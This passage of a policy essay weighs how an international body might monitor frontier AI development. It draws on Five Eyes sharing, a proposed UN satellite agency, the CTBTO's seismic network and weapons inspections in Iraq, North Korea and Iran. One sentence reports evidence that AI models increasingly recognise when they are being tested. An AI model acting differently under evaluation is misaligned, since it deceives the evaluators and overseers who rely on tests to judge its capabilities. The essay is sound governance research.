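The joint warning that six officials signed on 22 June 2026 shows how far the Five Eyes have gone on AI. Five of the officials lead the cyber security arms of the signals intelligence agencies, and the sixth heads the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Some outlets misattributed the warning. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) credited it to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, which brings together the bodies that oversee the agencies.

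NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) is also milder than the press reports that models able to cripple governments were months away. In it, the officials expect frontier AI to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace, and add: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They advise organisations to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse for breaches. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call to Canadian organisations. The officials do not propose monitoring AI developers or pooling intelligence about them.

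At the first meeting of their international network, government institutes that test AI models committed to sharing research, results of their own tests and technical tools "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) suggests how the British and American institutes could interpret that phrase. They would ask whether information is a company's property, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers were no, they would share it with the whole network. If either was yes, they would withhold it or perhaps give it to a trusted ally. They would judge unclear cases one by one.

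On this test, the institutes would freely share testing standards, software and definitions of an AI incident. They would hold back access to unreleased models, results from those models, and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies. Thurnherr mainly worries that companies that cooperate voluntarily would stop if their secrets leaked. Her advice is sensible for an institute that depends on goodwill, but it would deny other countries the evidence they most need to learn of a dangerous model early.

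Britain and Canada have gone further. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes an agreement, announced on 13 October, to exchange information on frontier models regularly and use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting. The two countries will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests between their institutes. So the alliance's secure channels are already available for AI, at least between two members. But the agreement includes no power to inspect companies or compel them to disclose information, and most of the companies that matter are American.

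Those companies use some of their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Bello gives the example of OpenAI, which in October 2026 published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model. Outsiders learned what the model could do when the company chose to show them. The EU's AI Act offers limited help, because it mostly regulates how people use AI, and its compute threshold is only a rough substitute for measuring ability. The Act's code of practice lets each company define its own risk levels.

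Access alone would not be enough either. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take an expert about 17 hours, but warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Bello also cites evidence that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

Leaders from 29 countries and the European Commission, including Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, have backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Bello objects that governments can't act on a threshold unless they have defined it together and know when a model has crossed it.

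### What a wider body could copy

Several Five Eyes practices do not require much trust. Any group of states could agree on common report formats, exchange liaison officers and make members accept security rules before they join. The duty to describe withheld material is also worth copying, although a rival might learn something from the description. States could also share by default any material that reveals little about how they got it, such as commercial satellite images and shipping records for chips.

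Members of a multinational AI monitoring body could not easily copy the Five Eyes' sharing of raw intercepts, because a rival that learned which messages an agency could read would change its codes. The Spectator describes the alliance as a historical accident that "could never be rebuilt". NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* credits bonds "forged in the heat of a world war" and strengthened by decades of teamwork. Yet Britain and the United States agreed to share all their raw traffic in 1946, after only a few years of working together. The common enemy seems to have mattered more than the length of the partnership. That gives some hope that fear of superintelligence could bring governments together, but only if they come to fear it as they feared Germany and Japan.

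Allied cooperation on the atomic bomb is a less hopeful comparison. Congress ended it in 1946, the same year the United States and Britain signed their signals intelligence agreement, and advanced AI looks more like the bomb than like Soviet radio messages.

Wider membership has also meant shallower sharing. The five have opened some meetings to other European and Pacific countries, and a French official has described a "Five Eyes plus France" group. Lux Ex Umbra doubts that this will lead to anything like the original members' daily integration. An AI body could similarly share intercepts with a few members and only finished reports with the rest, but the rest would then be voting on sanctions without having seen the evidence.

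The choice of target is the hardest part of the Five Eyes arrangement to adapt. The 1955–56 text covers "foreign communications" and defines a foreign country as any except the United States and the Commonwealth. The partners agreed to share what they learned about other countries, not about each other, and a body that also monitored American companies would have to drop that limit. New Zealand lost much of its American intelligence over a ban on ships, and Britain would risk far more if GCHQ reported a company in California. To monitor members' own laboratories, an allied body would do better to rely on access granted by the host government, such as a larger version of the coordinated tests that Britain and Canada are exploring. It could then use interception mainly to find projects elsewhere.

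## International bodies with their own sensors: satellites and nuclear tests

One way to deal with members that withhold intelligence is to give the monitoring body its own sensors, which governments have considered for arms control at least twice. In 1978 France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which never got beyond a study. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions. In both cases governments had to settle who would see the data and who would decide whether a state had cheated, even though neither plan involved reading private messages.

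### A satellite agency for the United Nations

President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France proposed a UN satellite monitoring agency to the General Assembly in May 1978. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check their arms treaties with each other, and other governments had to rely on what the two chose to tell them. A French government memorandum described an agency, open to every member state, that would collect and interpret satellite images to monitor disarmament agreements and help settle disputes.

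The agency would have had little power. It could have monitored an existing treaty only if all the parties accepted its help. A state could have reported another it suspected, but the agency would have needed the suspect's consent to investigate, unless the UN Security Council took up the matter. Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, so France was giving up much of their advantage by requiring consent, presumably to make the agency easier to accept.

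Experts nominated by their governments studied the plan and gave their first conclusions in the United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979). Images with a resolution of three to five metres would be enough to find large weapons, but identifying most weapons would require a resolution of about half a metre, which only a few national systems could achieve. Satellites could not verify compliance with the treaty against nuclear weapons on the seabed, and could verify compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty only alongside the nuclear inspectorate.

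The experts' full report, the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), estimated the cost of the three stages that France had suggested. Dorn's *Peacekeeping Satellites* (1987), a book chapter in favour of the agency, gives the estimates.

| Stage | What the agency would have | Estimated cost in 1980 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A centre to process images from states' satellites | $8 million to set up and $25–30 million a year to run, plus any charge for the images |
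| 2 | Ground stations receiving directly from those satellites | $60–80 million to build ten |
| 3 | Its own satellites | About $1 billion for a system of three, or $1.5 billion over ten years for one manoeuvrable close-up satellite |

The experts calculated that even the last stage would cost less than 1 percent of the world's military spending each year. They also found nothing in international law, including space law, that would stop an intergovernmental organisation from monitoring countries by satellite. But states would have to create the agency by treaty, and no government took the lead in negotiating one.

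### Why the superpowers opposed it

Washington replied in April 1979 that the agency was "neither feasible nor desirable". A companion United Nations report of governments' replies sets out its reasons, which apply almost word for word to a body that pooled intercepts. If members had to agree unanimously on where to point the satellites and what the pictures meant, they would soon be paralysed, but few states would let a majority decide matters of national security. Many members would see sensitive data about treaties they had not signed, and any limits on access would be hard to agree and probably impossible to enforce. The agency's analysts would also lack other secret information that experts use to interpret images.

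The Americans did not think the agency could rely on national satellites either, because releasing their images would reveal how good the satellites were and help violators hide. They thought that if the agency bought its own, it would have to choose them for treaties that nobody had yet written, and that the whole scheme might cost as much as the UN's budget. Stansfield Turner, who supported this position as head of the CIA, later called it a mistake and gave a blunter reason for it: "We wanted exclusive control over the data we could gather".

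Moscow's reasons are harder to establish, because the 1979 collection contains no Soviet reply. The Soviet Union and the United States both abstained when the General Assembly voted for studies of the plan in 1978 and 1979. In 1982 the Soviet Union voted against taking the plan further, while the United States abstained and 126 countries voted in favour. Secrecy is a plausible motive, since Nikita Khrushchev had rejected an American offer of mutual inspection flights in 1955 as an espionage plot. Cuba, a Soviet ally, wanted each treaty to have its own method of checking compliance and argued that a general agency would get in the way. But by 1988 Moscow was proposing an international monitoring agency.

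Doyle (1998), in *Confidence Building Measures Using Space Resources*, blames cost for the plan's failure. Cost may explain why nobody bought satellites for the UN, but not why the UN never got even the image centre, which would have cost under $100 million for its first three years. In 1991 the Western European Union, a European defence alliance, agreed to spend about $43 million over three years on a similar centre with some 30 staff. Doyle calls it the only successful international effort of its type up to 1998. Unlike the UN's members, the Europeans didn't have to share their centre with rivals.

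Canada's studies of PAXSAT, a proposed satellite for verifying multilateral treaties, came closer to signals intelligence. In the mid-1980s Spar Aerospace examined two versions for Canada's foreign ministry. One would have inspected other satellites for weapons, partly by picking up their radio signals. The other would have counted troops and vehicles in Europe, and Spar considered electronic intelligence sensors for it alongside cameras and radar. These were engineering studies of military emissions, and they did not settle who would have access to the data.

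### Three inspections or seven

Negotiations over a nuclear test ban had run into the problem of intrusive inspections much earlier. Around 1960, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of unexplained tremors. According to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 visits a year in August 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer the following year, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

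The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, explained the larger numbers in a letter reproduced in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963). Washington wanted one inspection for every five unexplained tremors. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such tremors a year on their territory, which meant 12 inspections, while the Americans thought there were more and would have wanted up to 20. In November 1962 Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that improved instruments would let Washington accept eight to ten. Kuznetsov insisted on two or three. The Soviet side later claimed that Dean had offered three, but Dean flatly denied it.

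By February 1963 Washington was asking for seven on-site inspections a year. To estimate how much the remaining gap mattered, suppose that there were 60 unexplained tremors a year, that inspectors chose among them at random, and that they always recognised a test when they reached one.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a state that tested once | Chance of catching a state that tested ten times |
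|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 43% |
| 7 | 12% | 74% |
| 12 | 20% | 91% |

Seven inspections would have deterred a series of tests much better than three, but neither number would have done much to deter a single test. Real inspectors would have done better than chance by choosing the most suspicious tremors. The comparison is still discouraging for AI monitoring, because weapons designers usually need many tests, while a developer who breaks a training limit might need only one successful run.

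The Harvard Crimson wrote in March 1963 that the two sides had tacitly conceded the main points. By coming down to seven, Washington had accepted that few inspections were enough, and Moscow no longer seemed to think that three would hurt it. The next month, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the American and British ambassadors offered about 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year. That offer failed too, and by then Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw his own.

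### A network that reports and does not judge

In 1996 the UN adopted a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine that have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in the summer of 2026.

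The organisation has built most of its network without waiting for them. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, with about 90 percent of these facilities running. Seismic stations detect tremors in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect sound waves too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which the laboratories can analyse. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, a conference abstract, lists 170 seismic and 60 infrasound stations in the plan, which leaves 91 hydroacoustic and radionuclide stations.

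All this goes to a data centre in Vienna, which processes it and, as CTBTO (2025) explains, passes the data and its own analyses to member states. Every member is entitled to the same recordings. The centre can describe an event, but the member states decide whether it was a nuclear test. This keeps the staff out of the kind of dispute Washington had predicted for a satellite agency, with members voting on whether a powerful state had cheated. Access to the data also lets a small country check a large one's accusations without running its own worldwide network of sensors.

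The system detected all six tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. This record is impressive, but it doesn't fully show how well the network would detect a secret test, because North Korea announced these explosions and presumably wanted them noticed. A state trying to hide a test would use a smaller explosion and muffle it.

### The disputed test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He said China had used "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the tremor. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations under the treaty. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United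 States to resume testing, as President Trump had said in October 2025 that it would.

The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. He gave more detail eleven days later (CTBTO, 2026). The network had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart, at coordinates about 60 kilometres from each other. It can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and these events were far smaller. Floyd said nobody could determine their cause with confidence from this data alone.

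Decoupling makes that uncertainty hard to remove. Liang cites a 2012 American scientific review, which found that decoupling can reduce a test's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock and up to 70 in salt. A 300-tonne explosion in hard rock could therefore look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes. Analysts disagree about which figure applies at Lop Nur, China's test site. Liang notes that earlier Chinese tests took place in granite and other rock, while Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think the salt lake there suits decoupling.

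Other evidence was inconclusive. The Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR found a small signal consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the claim. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change at the northern tunnels, but China could have used another part of the site. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, no other government had confirmed the accusation by mid-February. American agencies may hold better evidence that they have not released.

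The network's findings gave each government some support. China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's first statement to rebut the charge (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026), although the network cannot rule out explosions too small for it to identify. The second statement confirmed that the ground had shaken at the time Washington named. An inspection might have settled the question, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. The organisation still rehearses them, and about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026).

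### Why an explosion is easier to detect than a training run

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, and no government can encrypt them or stop them at its border. Stations in neighbouring countries record them whether or not the tester cooperates. Explosions push the ground outwards, while earthquakes usually slide one block of rock past another, so the two tend to produce different mixtures of waves. If radioactive gas escapes, it can provide evidence that the explosion was nuclear.

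A training run has no signature like this, since its heat and power use look much like those of permitted work. Monitors do have more time to detect one, because an explosion is over in a fraction of a second, while a cluster of 1,000 chips would need days to reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

Undetected violations also matter more for AI than for nuclear testing. Liang reports that nuclear tests below 100 tonnes would help mainly with safety and simple low-yield weapons, though somewhat larger tests could help improve designs. A hidden cluster too small for satellites to identify reliably could still exceed MIRI's limit and keep running.

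### Does better monitoring raise the demand for proof?

Daley argues that AI monitoring could be self-defeating. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare any training run above a certain size in advance. To check this, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. The answers would also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

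The inspected government would therefore limit what it handed over. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would use the resulting doubt to demand stronger proof, which would require more access and revive the fear of spying. Daley expects better software to speed up this cycle. It would help detect cheating, but it would also let analysts work out a laboratory's schedule by combining harmless-looking records with satellite images and job advertisements. Governments would have to consider what a rival's future software could extract from records they released today.

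The 1963 dispute supports only half of this. Fear of spying kept the Soviet offer at two or three inspections, whatever American scientists proposed. Daley also notes that opponents of a test ban made the most of decoupling, a real technique whose practical value was uncertain. But Daley's cycle predicts that better instruments would raise the demand for proof, whereas improvements in seismology lowered the official American demand from 20 inspections in 1960 to eight to ten in 1962, seven in early 1963 and about four that April.

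The 2026 accusation fits his argument better, because the dispute is now about explosions just too small for the network to identify. Even so, seismic recordings reveal few secrets, so governments have little reason to restrict access to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes checking nuclear arsenals by remote sensing alone, since Russia objects to intrusive visits. If this worked, better sensors would make verification less intrusive, but the proposal depends on analysts being able to recognise the weapons from a distance.

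A simpler explanation for failed agreements is that governments stop wanting them. The Alva Myrdal Centre finds no new agreements with verified compliance in the 2000s. It thinks this is because such deals need mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable, and that time passed after the Cold War. Satellites have improved greatly since then, yet New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Daley accepts that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

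His cycle is most likely to start where a check requires access to the secrets themselves, as checks on training usually would. He therefore wants "filterability", meaning that a monitoring channel should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected party confirm what monitors took and kept. He calls it a conjecture that this could work against a determined state. He also recommends that laboratories, chip makers and agencies test methods together before negotiating positions harden, as a group of scientists did for two decades before the test-ban treaty, but in much shorter rounds.

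Interception fails the filterability test almost by definition, because it gathers whatever passes through the channel and the target cannot audit it. A government that feared interception could not hand over less, so it would hide its communications better, which would make the body's main source less useful.

### Equal access to intercepts

The CTBTO can share raw data with all its members because a seismogram reveals little about how it was collected. An intercept can expose its source. This is already a problem for the unfiltered sharing in MIRI's draft, and equal access would extend it to every member. If the body recorded two engineers in Shenzhen discussing a forbidden training run, the Chinese government might imprison them before the members met, and other governments would receive any trade secrets and private remarks in the call.

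Withholding the recording from China would protect the source, but China would again be accused on secret evidence, the problem that makes an allied body hard for Beijing to accept. China's ambassador could quote Floyd in 2026 because the evidence came from a network that belonged to neither side.

Turner's later idea of an Open Skies Agency suggests a compromise. The United States could have withheld satellite data to protect a method of collection, but would have sent the agency some information regularly, no matter whose conduct it exposed. An AI body could similarly share satellite images, chip records and power measurements with all its members, and use intercepts only to decide where to point its sensors or send inspectors, much as nuclear inspectors have used satellite images from governments. Members could then check the evidence behind an accusation without seeing the intercept that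 led to it. An intercept might, however, be the only evidence of a small hidden cluster.

The CTBTO's other rule, that states make the judgments, fits badly with a body whose findings are meant to trigger sanctions. In 2026 the United States and China drew opposite conclusions about the same few seconds in June 2020, and the organisation had no authority to decide between them. Automatic sanctions would need a binding finding, and the members of the test-ban treaty kept the power to make one for themselves.

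## Inspectors who relied on states' intelligence: Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The CTBTO can leave judgement to its members because they all have the same recordings. Weapons inspectors have more often relied on intelligence that one or two governments chose to share. In Iraq, North Korea and Iran, this intelligence led inspectors to things they would probably have missed. In Iraq and Iran, it also gave the host government a reason, or an excuse, to keep inspectors out.

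### How UNSCOM came to intercept Iraqi radio

After the 1991 Gulf War the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme. By early 1999, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999), UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and dealt with more than 88,000 chemical munitions.

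UNSCOM began with no means of collecting its own intelligence and relied on what governments gave it, as the Washington Institute explained at the time. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. An American inspector, Scott Ritter, thought the CIA's analysis of the photographs was poor, so with his chairman's permission he took them to Israel. Israeli analysts could often tell him who worked in a building or what had gone into it. Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) describes how some American officials resented losing control of what UNSCOM knew.

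Even so, inspectors kept arriving at empty buildings. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected and revealed how much they had missed, including a factory for biological weapons. UNSCOM then decided to study how Iraq was hiding material. Ritter proposed that inspectors carry commercial radio scanners supplied by Israel, and the chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, approved the plan in 1996. According to a Washington Post report that Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, inspectors recorded coded Iraqi radio traffic and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The messages included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide material. The translations came too late to catch anyone in the act, but they showed how the Iraqis moved the material.

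The units hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so information that helped inspectors find a missile could also help a foreign government find him. Ekeus warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997. Ritter said his team discarded anything it learned about Saddam's personal safety, according to a press report archived by the Global Policy Forum, but the agencies decoding the recordings had no reason to do the same.

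In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic receivers that sent the traffic to the NSA by satellite. American officials said this protected inspectors, whom the Iraqis might have harmed if they had found the scanners. Ritter said Washington wanted sole control of the results. From then on, only Ekeus's successor, the Australian Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see the material. Israel's code-breakers had returned full transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones. UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans let them visit the NSA to look at the raw intercepts. Washington withheld anything it considered irrelevant to the weapons search, including material that might help it destabilise Saddam's government.

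### The antennas in the camera relays

UNSCOM's leaders knew about the scanners, but according to the Washington Post reporter Gellman (1999), they did not know about a second operation. UNSCOM watched distant Iraqi sites with video cameras, and for years inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations to pick up microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which are hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites.

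Most of this traffic had nothing to do with banned weapons. Washington told neither Ekeus nor Butler, though Gellman's sources said the CIA had informed Duelfer. One American official explained that the United States did not want to depend on "a multinational body that might or might not continue to operate". In 1997 Britain's GCHQ intercepted a message in which an Iranian agent in Baghdad speculated that Americans were running an interception operation from the UN's offices. GCHQ asked the NSA about it and got no explanation.

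Gellman relied on anonymous officials, and the government did not confirm his account. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quoted a White House spokesman as saying that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM. Ekeus at first doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. He later told Frontline that ordering the operation had been "a fatal lack of judgment".

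### What the spying did to UNSCOM

Iraq had already shut out the inspectors when the first reports of spying appeared in January 1999. It had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the remaining staff left in December, just before American and British air strikes. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it turned out to be at least partly right. Gellman reported that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had evidence he considered convincing that inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government.

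Butler, who already had critics in the Security Council, announced in February that he would not seek another term. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* judged that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The affair gave Russia, France and China, which already wanted to lift sanctions, a strong argument against sending UNSCOM back. David Kay, who had led early nuclear inspections, instead blamed Iraq, which had obstructed inspectors from the start, and thought Ritter had done harm by talking. No inspector searched Iraq for chemical or biological weapons again until November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM left.

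Washington got mixed results in return for this damage. Military planners valued the microwave traffic, according to Gellman's sources, but American officials told the Post that the material they had kept from the scanner operation was of little use against Saddam.

### Rules for a successor

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which the former IAEA head Hans Blix came to lead. UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) followed a review panel's advice on making the commission less open to capture.

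| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly lent and paid by governments | Mostly UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government |
| Intelligence coming in | Through several channels, including Ritter's own contacts | Only through the chairman and one office, which had to assess it critically |
| Intelligence going out | Recordings went to national agencies for decoding | None, apart from questions to clarify what a government had sent |
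| Equipment in Iraq | American technicians built and ran the camera relays | UNMOVIC's own technical division would install and maintain it |

The most contested rule was that intelligence should flow only one way, from governments to inspectors. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that two-way sharing had produced many of the best inspections of the 1990s. If a government tells inspectors that a warehouse contains centrifuge parts and they find only tractors, reporting this shows the government that its informant is unreliable. If they don't report it, the same informant may mislead them again. Governments also needed inspectors' findings to prosecute companies that had sold Iraq banned equipment. The institute would have allowed two-way sharing under controlled procedures while still forbidding states to use inspectors for their own spying.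 UNSCOM's history suggests that sharing is difficult to keep separate from spying once most of the experts come from intelligence services.

The staffing rules also made it harder to keep UNSCOM's staff. About two-thirds of its professionals had left by April 2000, and those still there on government contracts had to compete for the new UN posts. Independence also brought in little intelligence at first. Before his inspectors went to Iraq, Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that his contacts with national agencies had produced nothing significant. He also had nothing to substantiate press reports that Iraq was rearming.

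UNMOVIC avoided a scandal like UNSCOM's, but it worked inside Iraq for less than four months before the American-led invasion of March 2003. That is too short to show that the rules would have lasted.

### Iraq in 2003: when the intelligence was wrong

UNSCOM's problem had been that a powerful member took too much information from the inspectors, but in 2003 the problem was the information powerful members gave them. A speaker at the Carnegie Council (2011) recalled the presentation by Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, as the most prominent use of intelligence in the Security Council to argue for war. Powell showed satellite photographs and played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles. The intercepts were genuine, but they could be misread, because officers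 who talk about clearing a site may be hiding something or just tidying up before an inspection.

The IAEA exposed one false claim before the Iraq war. The United States had given it documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Inspectors compared their format, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The invasion still began within two weeks.

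Inspectors made this check without spies, but they needed the original documents, because they could not have spotted a false signature in a summary. An AI monitoring body that received only finished reports from its members could not examine the evidence this way. A recording of two engineers would also be harder to test than a letter on government paper.

### North Korea: samples and satellites

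A decade earlier the IAEA had used outside intelligence to confirm what it had already found itself. In 1992 North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said this was all it had, and that it had extracted the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Extraction leaves radioactive waste, and the mixture of isotopes in the waste should have matched the plutonium but did not. The agency's analyses also showed several extractions, according to a United Nations account. North Korea must therefore have made more plutonium than it had declared, but the agency could not say whether the difference was grams or kilograms, and a bomb takes several kilograms.

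The United States then supplied satellite images of two structures that looked like stores for nuclear waste. The waste could have shown how much plutonium was missing. In an oral history published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former participant recalls the IAEA's governing board looking at pictures of the waste area before and after someone had covered it with earth and planted trees. The board had never received such a briefing, and it backed the request for a special inspection, which lets the agency visit places a state has not declared.

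North Korea refused. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that the agency invoked the procedure in February 1993 and that its board found North Korea in breach of its obligations on 1 April. Between those dates, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it later suspended the withdrawal. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993) recounts that the Security Council called on it to comply in May. By December the IAEA was reporting that its access had worsened, with no inspections since September. The following May, North Korea was unloading fuel rods that could have revealed the reactor's history. Blix, then head of the agency, warned that the chance to measure them would disappear within days, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Former US president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and helped arrange a deal, but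 inspectors never examined the two suspected waste stores.

The IAEA's detection of North Korea's under-reporting was close to ideal. Two unrelated sources agreed, one produced by the agency itself and the other available for its members to see. But the agency had no power to act on the result. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) points out that it can only report to its members and the Security Council, which decide on sanctions. The success may also have made North Korea warier. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal official, told NK News that a country the agency had once caught under-reporting was unlikely to invite it back voluntarily, except as part of a wider deal.

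### Iran: disputed documents

An Iranian opposition group, not a government or an inspector, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspections then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Over the following years, governments gave the IAEA documents that they said described Iranian research on nuclear weapons.

When the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, suggested in 2011 that Iran had done such work, he relied partly on this material. Russia protested, and its diplomats had already been using the phrase "intelligence-driven" in these debates, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). Russia also had a wider reason to object, because the agency was moving from checking declared buildings one by one to judging a state's nuclear activities as a whole, which left more room for outside information. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported that Russian officials asked at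 board meetings whether this would bias the agency's findings.

The largest collection came from Israel, which said in 2018 that its agents had taken a nuclear archive from Tehran. When the IAEA asked Iran questions based on state intelligence, Iran replied that the papers were fabricated and that receiving them from other states gave the agency no right to demand answers. An article in *Russia in Global Affairs* leaves open whether the archive is genuine, but criticizes the IAEA for having no transparent way of vetting such material, even though outside intelligence has led to almost all the board's findings that a state had broken the rules.

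Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, says in an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that a government may tell the agency a country is buying equipment on the black market, but insist that the agency neither name the source nor show the accused the evidence. The agency cannot check such intelligence, so in Rauf's view it may ask questions based on it but needs other evidence to go further. The IAEA found such evidence in at least one disputed case. After Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, named a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran in 2018, inspectors took samples there and found uranium particles. Iran then had to explain the particles, though it could still dispute the papers.

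### From accusation to closed doors, 2025–2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked within a day, and the United States joined the attack. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. In November the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand access to the damaged sites, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Russia and China voted against the demand.

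Some inspections resumed, and by early 2026 the agency had been able to check every site the strikes had not hit, according to a Russian statement published by Iran Watch. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February, and inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

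The agency acknowledged that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material in its report of 13 November, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the agency last located before the 2025 strikes, would be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. The agency also does not know where in Isfahan one declared enrichment plant is, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

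Iran now describes inspection as a way of choosing targets. The United States sits on the IAEA's board, so it learns what inspectors find. According to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian outlet ABNA, Iran's government argues that nothing would stop the United States from using those findings in another attack. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the agency probably wanted to visit the bombed sites to see how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He said Iran would refuse access until the war was over for good.

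A government hiding undeclared uranium would make the same argument, so Iran's statements are weak evidence that the IAEA leaks. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, sees no technical obstacle to inspections. Rauf, who thinks Grossi has restored the agency's reputation for independence, denies that its reports were the basis for the attacks, but accepts that people will connect the two when bombs follow a report so closely. The spying on Iraq makes the suspicion easier to believe. American officials used the inspectors there as cover because they thought discovery unlikely and the information worth the risk, and a government at war could reason the same way.

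### Depending on members or serving one of them

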